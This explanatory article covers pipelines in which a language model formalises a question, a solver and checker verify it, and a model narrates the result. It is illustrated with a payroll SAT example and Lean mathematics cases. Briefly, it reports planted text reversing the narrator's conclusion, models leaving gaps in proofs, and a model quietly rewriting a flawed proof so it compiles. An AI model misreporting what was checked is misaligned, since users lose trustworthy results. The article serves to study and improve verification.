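# Checking a solver's answer before a language model explains it

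## How a solver, a checker and a language model are combined

A solver is a program that solves formally stated problems, such as whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, whether a statement follows from given premises, or which of many possible routes is shortest. Solvers are exact, but they accept only formal input and return terse formal output. A language model can translate between this formal notation and ordinary language. In one design, a language model turns a user's question into a formal statement, a solver solves it, a separate program called a checker confirms the solver's answer, and a language model in the role of narrator explains the result in ordinary language.

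Solvers and language models have different weaknesses. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a tutorial on combining them, Szeider (2026) notes that modern solvers for Boolean logic routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, but almost nobody who can describe a fair timetable in words could write the constraints that define "fair". Language models handle such descriptions fluently and flexibly but are unreliable at exact reasoning.

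### A question and its formula

Suppose a company's security officer asks, "Can a contractor read payroll files?" Three rules apply: payroll readers are in Finance, Finance staff are vetted, and contractors are not vetted. A solver cannot use these sentences until they are translated into formal terms. "Formalisation" means both this translation and the statement it produces. Four variables, each true or false, describe an arbitrary person: r (can read payroll files), f (is in Finance), t (is vetted) and c (is a contractor). With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the rules and the question become five clauses, which must all be true at once.

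| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (¬r∨f) | If the person can read payroll files, the person is in Finance |
| (¬f∨t) | If the person is in Finance, the person is vetted |
| (¬c∨¬t) | If the person is a contractor, the person is not vetted |
| (c) | The person is a contractor |
| (r) | The person can read payroll files |

A SAT (satisfiability) solver searches for a way to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. No such assignment exists here. The clause (r) makes r true, which forces f to be true, which in turn forces t to be true. But the clause (c) makes c true, which forces t to be false. The solver's formal output, called its verdict, is therefore "unsatisfiable".

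A decoding rule turns the solver's result into the conclusion about the company that the officer needs. The formula describes a contractor who can read payroll files, so "unsatisfiable" means that no contractor can, and the reply is no. "Satisfiable" would have meant that such a contractor is possible under the rules.

Other solvers take richer input. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers add arithmetic and other kinds of data to Boolean logic, and first-order theorem provers work with statements about "all" and "some". Optimisation solvers return verdicts such as "optimal value 11".

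### Certificates and checkers

Solvers are complicated programs that can have bugs, so a one-word verdict may be wrong. Many solvers can therefore also output a certificate, which is extra data that another program can use to confirm the verdict without assuming the solver is correct.

The certificate for a "yes" answer is a witness, which is a concrete assignment, plan or solution. If the officer drops the clause (c) and asks whether anyone at all can read the files, the formula becomes satisfiable. The witness sets r, f and t to true and c to false, and the checker tests it by substituting those values into the four remaining clauses. A "no" answer has no assignment to substitute, so its certificate is a refutation, a step-by-step derivation of a contradiction like the one above, written so that a program can follow it line by line. The checker takes the formula, the verdict and the certificate,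 and accepts or rejects. It is sound if it accepts only correct verdicts. Following a derivation is easier than finding one, so a checker can be far simpler than the solver.

Mathematicians divide the work in the same way. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. There are usually so many steps that a computer has to do the checking, using software called a proof assistant. Mathematicians most often use Lean, which Taylor describes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) as both a programming language and a tool for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every proof step, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

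A theorem can be verified before mathematicians can explain why it is true, as happened with the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge found the proof working with the language model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. A four-page note accompanied the code, but Maier reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that there was no paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the Riemann Hypothesis as Lean's mathematical library states it and, separately, that the proof is valid according to the kernel and several other checkers. The announcement looks forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas.

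### Why a model's own reasoning is not enough

A current language model can answer the payroll question unaided and write out its steps. Those steps are text sampled from a probability distribution, and Huang and Deng point out in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) that they carry no formal guarantee. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit code with scanning software, cites earlier findings that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer.

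In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether a set of premises showed that platypuses are reptiles. The model wrote that the premises contained no evidence for this, which supports the label "uncertain", but then answered "false". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that most of the models tested tended to write a proof with gaps rather than no proof at all. Half of the 200 proofs by DeepSeek-V3 contained words such as "skip" or "omit".

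Models are far stronger now than when either of these was the state of the art, and their errors are rarer and harder to spot. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of the papers without such code have since been retracted because of a sign error. That is a low rate, but readers had no way to tell which of the unchecked papers contained the error.

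One remedy is to have the model check itself, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct an error when it appears to come from someone else but miss the same error in their own output. The miss rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and averages 64.5% across fourteen open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Appending the word "Wait" cut that rate by 89.3%, so the models evidently could correct their own errors but did not. Training models to check their own solutions also helps. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that it made even small models much more accurate at judging them.

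Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured what a judging model adds. They ran 37 models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku and small satisfiability problems, and computed

gain = precision − accuracy,

where accuracy is the share of all proposed answers that are correct and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when it judged those of an unrelated model. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the judge let through. Part of the reason may be that reasoning models already check themselves as they go: phrases like "let me check" turned up in 96% of the outputs of one model family, Qwen3, which leaves a second look little to add.

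These were open models of at most 72 billion parameters. Newer ones will score differently, but a model's judgement will still have an error rate, which somebody must estimate on problems with known answers. A sound checker has a precision of 1 by definition, however poor the solver, but it guarantees only the formal statement. *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes this point about systems in which a model writes both the statements and the proofs. The kernel checks the proofs, but the statements remain the model's own declarations.

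### The systems of 2023

Researchers used solvers for the reasoning before they considered how to present the result to the user. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a language model formalises the problem and passes it to a solver, and an "interpreter" turns the output into an answer. *LINC* translates the premises into first-order logic several times, runs the theorem prover Prover9 on each version, and takes a majority vote among the labels "true", "false" and "uncertain". *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has the model write only a specification and leaves the rest to Z3, an SMT solver.

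The approach often raised accuracy. With GPT-4, Logic-LM scored 79.7% on ProofWriter, a set of synthetic logic puzzles, compared with 68.1% when GPT-4 reasoned step by step in prose. But on FOLIO, a set of problems that experts wrote in more natural language, Olausson and colleagues found no significant difference between LINC (72.5%) and GPT-4's own reasoning (75.3%).

All three teams scored answers, but none measured how faithfully the result was reported, an omission that Huang and Deng single out. This did little harm at the time because the systems reported very little. In the Logic-LM experiments, fixed rules mapped the solver's output to a multiple-choice option, and LINC output a label. When a formula would not run, however, Logic-LM fell back on the language model's own step-by-step reasoning, and the chosen option did not show which method had produced it. On a set of law-school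 admission questions, only 32.6% of GPT-4's formulas ran at the first attempt, so about two thirds of the answers in that test did not come from the solver.

Ye and colleagues did not use certificates either. They noted that their solvers could produce refutations, but their guarantee depended on the solver being sound and applied only to the specification that the language model had written.

Newer systems answer in sentences. In a session that Szeider reproduces, a user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals. The model writes the constraints and calls a solver, which returns a list of nine numbers, a total of 1564 and an "optimal" flag. The model then replies with the city names in order and a distance of 1564 km. The list of cities is a witness, so anyone with the distance table can check the total by adding up the tour. The claim that no shorter tour exists depends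 on the solver's flag. The model also does a small amount of narration when it converts the numbers to city names itself.

### The chain and its three conditions

Huang and Deng describe the full design as a chain:

question q → formula φ → verdict v with certificate c → checked verdict v → narrated answer a

A language model performs the first and last steps, so the same question may produce a different formula or answer on another run. The solver returns v and c, and the checker tests whether c supports v. A fixed decoding rule, ρ, assigns a conclusion to each verdict. In the payroll case, ρ(unsatisfiable) is "no contractor can".

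The chain works if three conditions hold. In the table below, D(φ) is the correct verdict on φ, φ* is the formula the user intended, and ê(a) is the conclusion a reader draws from the answer.

| Condition | Definition | A failure in the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful formalisation | D(φ) = D(φ*) | The first rule comes out reversed, as (¬f∨r), and the formula becomes satisfiable |
| Correct verdict | v = D(φ) | A bug in the solver yields "satisfiable" for the original five clauses |
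| Faithful narration | ê(a) = ρ(v) | The verdict is "unsatisfiable", but the answer reads "Yes, a contractor can" |

If all three hold, then ê(a) = ρ(v) = ρ(D(φ)) = ρ(D(φ*)), which is the true answer as long as the decoding rule is right. A correct final answer does not guarantee that all three hold, because with only two possible answers, two errors can cancel. For example, the reversed rule produces "satisfiable", which decodes to "a contractor can". If the narrator misstates this as "no contractor can", the officer gets the right answer, and a test that scores only final answers counts the run as a success.

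The certificate addresses only the second condition. It replaces the solver with the simpler checker in the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the user's conclusion to be right. Both uses of the language model remain in the trusted base, and this is a practical risk. In Huang and Deng's experiments, text planted in the narrator's input often reversed the conclusion while the verified verdict stayed correct.

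Their first condition is also lenient. It compares only verdicts, so a wrong formula counts as faithful whenever its verdict matches that of the right one. Suppose the model mistranslates the third rule as (¬r∨¬t), "payroll readers are not vetted". The formula is still unsatisfiable, and the officer is still told, correctly, that no contractor can read the files. But this formula rules out every reader, vetted or not, so if the officer then asks whether someone in Finance can read payroll files, the answer will wrongly be "no".

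The third condition has a similar gap, since it covers the conclusion but not the reasons. In the chain, the narrator receives the question, the formula and the verdict but no certificate, so it has to reconstruct any explanation of why no contractor can read the files. "No, because contractors have no network accounts" would pass because its conclusion matches the verdict. Where users will rely on the explanation as well as on the yes or no, "faithful" has to require both that the formalisation means what the user asked and that the explanation says exactly what was checked.

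## How a correct check can answer the wrong question

A checker confirms a verdict about the formula it receives. If that formula does not match the user's question, the user can get a wrong answer with a valid certificate. The text that accompanies a checked result can also make a different claim from the one the checker accepted. In every case below, the solver and the checker work correctly.

### The formula leaves something out

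Suppose the company lets managers grant anyone emergency access to payroll files, and the language model left this out when it wrote the payroll formula. Adding a fifth variable, e (has emergency access), fixes the first rule. The clause becomes (¬r∨f∨e), which means that if the person can read payroll files, they are in Finance or have emergency access. The other four clauses stay the same.

The solver's answer changes to "satisfiable", with the witness c = r = e = 1 and f = t = 0, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. This witness describes an unvetted contractor outside Finance who has emergency access. The checker substitutes these values and confirms that e = 1 satisfies the first clause, f = 0 the second, t = 0 the third, and c = r = 1 the last two. The officer now learns that a contractor can read the files.

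Both checks are correct. The earlier refutation is still a valid derivation from the original five clauses, but those clauses describe a company without emergency access. Studying the refutation more closely would not reveal the missing exception, because a refutation contains only what follows from the clauses.

Leaving out an exception makes a rule too strict and can produce a false "no", while leaving out a whole rule removes a constraint and can produce a false "yes". If the model drops the rule that contractors are not vetted, for example, the formula becomes satisfiable, and the witness is a vetted contractor in Finance. An officer will probably object that the company has no such people. A false "no" is more dangerous in a security review, and it is also harder to notice because it comes with no example. The officer would have to read the derivation and realize that one of its premises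 has exceptions.

Whether the exception belongs in the formula depends on what the officer meant. If the question was about ordinary working days, the formula also needs the clause (¬e), and the answer goes back to "no". The English question is ambiguous, so the model has to pick a reading. Unless the system reports that choice, the officer may never learn that the question had another reading.

### The rules describe nobody

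A formula can also contain too much. Suppose a staff handbook includes the sentence "everyone is vetted", which its writers meant to apply only to employees, and the model adds it to the original formula as a sixth clause, (t). Since contractors are not vetted, the rules now imply that there are no contractors. The solver can derive a contradiction from three clauses that don't involve payroll files: (t) and (¬c∨¬t) force c to be false, while (c) makes it true.

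The system now certifies "No contractor can read payroll files" only because there are no contractors to whom the claim applies, which is a worthless reason. If the officer asks whether some contractor is unable to read the files, the last clause changes from (r) to (¬r), but the same three clauses again give "unsatisfiable". The system would then certify both that no contractor can read the files and that every contractor can. Logicians call such claims vacuously true.

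The extra clause does no visible harm under the original rules, because the correct answer is "no" anyway. Once the emergency exception is in the formula, the correct answer is "yes", but the clause still rules out all contractors, so the officer receives a certified "no".

Proof assistants allow a similar error with objects that do not exist. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) constructs an example from the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. Suppose a textbook defines m as the least natural number n for which this equation has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve the equation. The textbook then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. In Lean, the standard function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets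 m = 0 and r = 1 without raising an error, and the kernel accepts a proof of the remark even though r is undefined in the textbook.

Bastounis and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from such examples. A faithful translator should refuse when the object does not exist, but they show that for a suitable family of equations, no program can always decide whether it exists. Even a program that could solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program ever stops) would fail. The result limits what any translator can guarantee on all possible texts, but it has little bearing on how often translators make mistakes on the texts people actually write. A translator can also avoid the decision by making the object's existence part of the statement to be proved. The kernel then accepts the code only if it contains a proof that the object exists.

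### The formal statement is not the claimed theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the blog Xena, gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false. It lets a, b, c and n range over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample.

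Lean compiles this statement because a false statement can still be well-formed, but the kernel will not accept a proof of it. Anyone who tries to prove the misstated theorem will fail and may then find the mistake. A system that looks for disproofs as well as proofs has less protection, because it could return the counterexample as a valid witness, and the narrator could then tell the user that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the theorem is harder to catch, because its proof succeeds and gives no one a reason to recheck the statement.

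The mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 include many weaker statements of this sort. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in its own right. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalisations were incomplete. A reader who sees Lean code next to a paper may wrongly assume that the kernel has checked the paper's main theorem.

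*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, describes a similar example from probability theory, where the Lean code covered only one special case of the result. The stronger statement had a separate written proof.

Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work. Human experts have extensively checked Lean's main library, Mathlib, but it lacks many of the definitions that advanced theorems need. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. In Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

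Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning is good for this theorem because the theorem says a list of groups is complete, so an error in one of the listed groups would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. The reasoning would be much weaker for a theorem that a wrong definition makes easier to prove.

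### The checked proof is not the written proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the proof that the kernel accepts may differ from the one that people read. The best-documented example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long asked whether, under these equations, a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen in three dimensions when a smooth external force drives the fluid.

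According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand agents running an internal OpenAI model produced the proof in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a Lean version. The Lean version is about 230,000 lines long, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). OpenAI describes the code as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper.

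The theorem stands. The Lean kernel accepted a proof of it, and *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) has since followed. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they object that it does not show that the 166-page paper is correct. They examine two places where the paper and the code differ.

The simpler of the two is Lemma 8.6. It concerns a smooth function F on a two-dimensional torus (a square with opposite edges joined) and an operator N that differentiates in one fixed direction. N⁻¹F is the function whose derivative in that direction is F. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions of the bound are:

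Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion about N⁻¹F.

The Lean proof uses an extra derivative because its method differs from the paper's. Both proofs write F as a Fourier series, a sum of waves with different frequencies k, and both lose one power of |k| when they undo N. The paper uses four extra derivatives, which leaves terms of size (1+|k|)⁻³, whose sum is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof applies a general lemma that requires the terms to shrink like a fourth power, so it uses a fifth derivative. Because the paper's sum converges, its stronger bound is probably right, but the Lean code does not prove it.

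The second divergence is in a bound and its proof. To show that two solutions of the constructed problem must be the same, the paper estimates a term involving their pressure difference. The paper's bound depends on a quantity B, which measures the difference in velocity within a region. The Lean bound also depends on A, which measures how steeply that difference varies, and the paper's inequality relating A to B cannot be used to remove A. The paper relies on a published theorem about the Riesz transform, a standard operator. The Lean proof instead uses an easier special case and a different inequality, so the kernel checked neither the paper's estimate nor the step that leads to it.

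Such divergences arise naturally from the way models write Lean proofs. A model drafts code using the written proof as a guide, submits it to the kernel, and revises it until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks only whether the code proves the formal theorem. If a step in the written proof is wrong, the model has to replace that step to finish.

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra, an OpenAI model, an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof that used the right factorisation. The code compiled, so a user who checked only that could have concluded that the original proof was correct.

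In the Navier–Stokes case, nobody has shown that the written proof contains an error. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift…*, reports Hansen as saying that the team does not claim the written proof is either wrong or correct, and that both versions may well be valid. The full headline includes the phrase "proof error", which is a stronger claim than the researchers make. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the dispute as partly about whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but the two documented examples concern intermediate steps, and the final theorem is not in question. Reed includes no response from OpenAI, and no later reply is known.

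The importance of the mismatch depends on what a reader wants from the paper. It doesn't affect someone who only needs to know whether forced blow-up is possible. But a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 with its four-derivative bound is relying on prose that the kernel never checked. OpenAI's phrase "the results presented in" the paper is accurate if it refers to the main theorem, but too broad if it includes the lemmas. The written proof, like a narrator's explanation, may give different reasons from the ones that passed the check.

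### The official wording is met but the question is not

The same Navier–Stokes theorem also drew the complaint that OpenAI had solved the wrong problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for settling whether the equations can blow up. Charles Fefferman's official problem statement, written in 2000, lists several results that would qualify. One of them, option C, allows an external force. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, in Scientific American, explains that OpenAI's theorem meets this option. Most experts, however, had been thinking about a fluid with no external force.

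There is a case for including the force. The mathematician Diego Córdoba, who had spent years on forced blow-up with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, told Howlett that all known fluids are under some kind of external force. But the force in this proof is precisely contrived to make the flow blow up, and is nothing like gravity. On 18 September, ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without such a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago concluded that the Clay problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

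A perfect translation would not have helped in this case, because the official wording allowed a force and a faithful formalisation allows one too. A strong solver will search everything the wording permits, including options the writers thought unimportant, and may find that the least interesting option is the easiest to prove. The payroll officer could have the same problem. "Can a contractor read payroll files?" might be translated perfectly as a question about written policy, when the officer is worried about whether the file server enforces that policy. The certified "no" would be true of the policy, but the officer still would not know whether contractors can open the files.

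Two months later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without an external force, which was the question most experts had in mind. Alpöge, who also released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that month, posted a Lean library of about 600,000 lines with the blow-up proof, but had not yet released its numerical part at the time of *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

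### How often formalisations are unfaithful

In *PAPER2LEAN*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many mistranslations remain after a system tries to remove them. Their system turns whole research papers into Lean code. One agent extracts each definition, lemma, theorem and relevant remark from the paper. A second translates the item into a Lean statement, a third compares the statement with the source, and a fourth repairs any mismatch, until the comparing agent accepts the statement. Other agents then write the proofs. If repeated attempts at a proof fail, the system may add assumptions it judges to be missing from the statement.

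The team ran the system on 20 mathematical optimisation papers published between 1983 and 2024, using GPT-5.6-Terra for all the agents. The code for every paper compiled with no gaps in the proofs. Four optimisation experts with Lean experience then compared the final statements with the papers, with two experts per paper. They counted a statement as faithful if it kept the original's meaning and scope in the context of the whole paper. A statement could restore an assumption made elsewhere in the paper, but it could not add an unsupported assumption that narrowed the claim, even if that made the proof possible.

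Bai and colleagues report that 473 of 494 items were faithful and 21, or 4.3%, were not. Their paper-by-paper figures add up to 24 unfaithful items out of 497, or 4.8%. The totals seem to differ because 494 is also the number of Lean files, and a few files contain more than one item. Either way, roughly one statement in twenty was wrong even though it had passed both the kernel and an automated comparison with the source.

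The errors were unevenly spread across the 20 papers. Four papers contained 21 of the 24 errors, and thirteen had none. In the worst paper, 6 of 24 statements were unfaithful. If the errors had fallen on items at random, about 13 papers would have contained at least one, but only seven did. One possible reason is that a paper's results share definitions and assumptions, so a single misreading can affect several statements. For someone who relies on a whole paper, the more useful figure is the seven in twenty that contained an error.

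One of the unfaithful items shows how little a proved statement can contain. The source remark says that the path traced by a certain system converges in a strong sense if the Kadec–Klee property holds. The Lean version leaves out the path. It assumes the Kadec–Klee property and concludes the same property, so its proof is a single word, the name of Lean's identity function. The original remark begins "by a similar argument", and Bai and colleagues think the agent missed the context that this phrase refers to.

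The agent that compared statements with their sources also passed this item. It ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the statement, and Lu and colleagues found that models gain least from judging their own work. But a different model might not have done the translation better. The team repeated the first stage on three of the papers with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and it and the original model each produced 80 acceptable statements out of 81.

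These rates come from one field and from papers whose theorems human mathematicians had already stated carefully. A model can go wrong in more ways when an ordinary user asks a loosely worded question. The audit counts only the errors the reviewers noticed.

Buzzard's 38 in 290 is the share of papers whose main theorem is missing from the code, so it cannot be averaged with a rate per statement or compared with one directly. A paper could pass Buzzard's test and still contain several unfaithful lemmas.

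Reports on a larger project were much worse, although the evidence is thinner. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent found that the proved part of the algebraic geometry book, about 60% of it, appeared to be exactly what Mathlib already contained. These were informal comments about individual books in an online discussion, not an audit of all 26. Meta's project included checks for faithfulness, but other AI models carried out most of them.

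## Confirming that the formal question is the one asked

A solver cannot compare a formula with the user's question, because the question is in ordinary language. But people and programs can examine which cases the formula permits and forbids, a language model can put it back into words, and a solver can compare it with a second formula. The procedure below uses these checks in five steps, starting with the one that takes the least work.

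### Step 1: Try cases with known answers

The user describes a few people whose status under the rules is clear. Substituting each person's values into the clauses shows, without a solver, whether the formula permits that person. The correct payroll rules, including the emergency exception, permit all four people in the table. Each person exposes a different mistake, because rules containing that mistake forbid them.

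| Person | Values | Mistake that the case exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | r = f = t = 1, c = e = 0 | The third rule became (¬r∨¬t), "payroll readers are not vetted" |
| Contractor without access | c = 1, r = f = t = e = 0 | The model added (t), "everyone is vetted" |
| Finance trainee without access | f = t = 1, r = c = e = 0 | The first rule came out reversed, as (¬f∨r) |
| Engineer using emergency access | r = t = e = 1, f = c = 0 | The model left out the emergency exception |

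The list should also include people whom the rules forbid, such as a vetted contractor. If the model leaves out the rule about contractors, the formula permits more people than the rules do, so only a forbidden case can reveal the error.

The weakness of this step is that somebody has to think of the right case. A payroll clerk is easy to think of, but only someone who remembers emergency access would think of the engineer, and that person would probably have mentioned emergency access in the first place.

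In mathematics, trivial cases often reveal that a formal statement is wrong. Setting a, b and c to zero refutes the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem on Xena. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) lists a published theorem about polynomials that fails for polynomials of degree 2 in zero variables. Checking numerical values also helps. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), which presents a method for auditing Lean projects, describes an expression for 12 to the power 1/7 in which Lean treated 1/7 as whole-number division. The exponent became 0, so the value became 1 instead of about 1.43.

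Definitions need their own tests. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) presents Theo, a system of agents that translates research papers into Lean. When a paper needs a concept that Lean's library lacks, one agent lists well-known properties it should have. Other agents write several versions of the definition and try to prove the properties for each. Theo then ranks the versions by the share of properties proved, a judging model's rating of their faithfulness, and their length.

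A proof may fail because the definition is wrong, because the definition is right but awkward to work with, or because the prover is too weak. A wrong definition can also pass if it happens to have all the listed properties.

### Step 2: Ask whether the rules allow anyone at all

The payroll formula consists of the rules and a query made up of two clauses, (c) and (r). An "unsatisfiable" verdict is uninformative if the rules allow no contractors, so the system runs the solver again with (c) but without (r).

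With the original rules, the solver returns "satisfiable" and a witness in which c is 1 and every other variable is 0. This witness describes an unvetted contractor without access. When the handbook's "everyone is vetted" is added as the clause (t), the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The company does have contractors, so this verdict is a sign that something is wrong. The refutation uses only (t), (¬c∨¬t) and (c), so those are the clauses to check.

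The other half of the query needs the same test. Dropping (c) and keeping (r) checks whether anybody can read the files. If the model mistranslated the third original rule as "payroll readers are not vetted", the solver returns "unsatisfiable", even though the payroll department reads the files every day.

A system needs this emptiness test only after an "unsatisfiable" verdict, since a "satisfiable" one already comes with a witness who is a contractor. An alarm does not prove that the formula is wrong, because some companies do ban contractors, so a person has to decide. The test also misses every error that still allows some contractors and some readers. For example, if the formula omits the emergency exception, the rules still allow both, so the test does not catch the false "no".

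In Lean, a theorem is vacuous if its assumptions contradict each other. The corresponding test is to construct an example that satisfies all the assumptions. A SAT solver always finds an answer for payroll rules, but a search for a mathematical example may run forever.

### Step 3: Put the formula back into words

In back-translation, a model that has not seen the question describes the formula in ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the description with the original question. A model that had seen the question might instead describe what the formula was supposed to mean. Given only the reversed clause (¬f∨r), a model should write that everyone in Finance can read payroll files. The officer, who said that everyone who can read payroll files is in Finance, can spot the difference without knowing any logic.

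Theo combines this blind comparison with a direct one. In two blind checks, a model translates the Lean code into words, and an agent compares the description with the source and lists any extra or missing assumptions. In two direct checks, a model compares the code itself with the source. Each pair of checks uses two different models. Another agent then decides whether each reported discrepancy is real. One confirmed error is enough to reject the statement.

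Before these checks, a tool strips the comments from the code. Models annotate the code they write, and a comment records what the writer intended, which may differ from what the code does. Suppose the formula without the emergency exception carried the comment "Finance staff or emergency access only". The describing model could copy the exception from the comment, and the comparison would miss the omission. Names can mislead in the same way, and stripping the comments doesn't remove them. For example, the false statement on Xena is named "FermatsLastTheorem".

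Back-translation cannot catch an error that is already in the source text. The handbook contains the sentence "everyone is vetted", so the two texts agree. Bastounis and colleagues add that the description may itself be an unfaithful translation, so the check can have the same problem it is meant to detect.

A reader can miss an error even when the description is accurate. The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem translates back as "no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ". A reader who starts the natural numbers at 1 would approve it without noticing that the formal version includes 0.

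### Step 4: Formalise twice and test for equivalence

A second model formalises the question without seeing the first version. Both must use the same variables with the same meanings, so somebody has to fix the vocabulary beforehand. If A and B are the two resulting sets of rules, they are equivalent when no assignment satisfies one but not the other. A solver can decide this in two calls:

A ∧ ¬B is unsatisfiable, and B ∧ ¬A is unsatisfiable.

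Suppose only B contains the emergency exception. The first call returns "unsatisfiable", because B permits everyone A permits. The second returns a witness such as r = e = 1 and f = t = c = 0, which represents a person outside Finance who reads payroll files through emergency access. The officer only has to say whether such a person can exist. The solver finds this case, which somebody had to think of in step 1.

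The comparison has to leave out the query because the original five-clause formula and the version with (¬r∨¬t) are both unsatisfiable, and any two unsatisfiable formulas are equivalent, since no assignment satisfies either. With (c) and (r) removed, the payroll clerk satisfies the original rules but not the mistranslated ones.

Lean has the opposite problem. Any two theorems with proofs imply each other, since a proof of the second can ignore the first. The equivalence test BEq therefore requires a proof of each statement that uses the other.

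*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) applied an adapted version of this test to translations of university-level mathematics. It paired 40 Lean statements that an expert had confirmed as faithful with other translations of the same sources, all of which had passed an automatic judge. BEq certified 113 of the 183 pairs as equivalent, including all 46 whose code was the same after normalisation but only 67 of the other 137. The remaining 70 pairs are unresolved because the search for a proof ran out of attempts. In Lean, a certificate is therefore useful evidence of equivalence, but the lack of one is little evidence against it. For payroll rules, the solver proves either that two translations are equivalent or that they are not.

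Two versions can agree and both be wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that different language models make correlated errors. Two models that read the same handbook would probably both include "everyone is vetted", and two models given an ambiguous question may choose the same wrong reading.

### Step 5: Have a person read the statement and its definitions

Someone who knows the subject reads the formal statement and every definition it depends on, which Mickus and Petkevičius call the statement closure. The closure leaves out definitions that experts have already vetted, such as those in Mathlib. It also leaves out the lemmas used in the proof, because the kernel has checked them and a strange lemma cannot change what the final theorem means. For the payroll formula, the officer reads five clauses and the meanings of the variables.

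Research mathematics can require far more reading. The statement of the classification of the finite simple groups depends on 5,600 lines of definitions, and the proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000. According to Xena, the file that states the classification imports over 250,000 lines of code, but the reader can skip roughly 98% of them.

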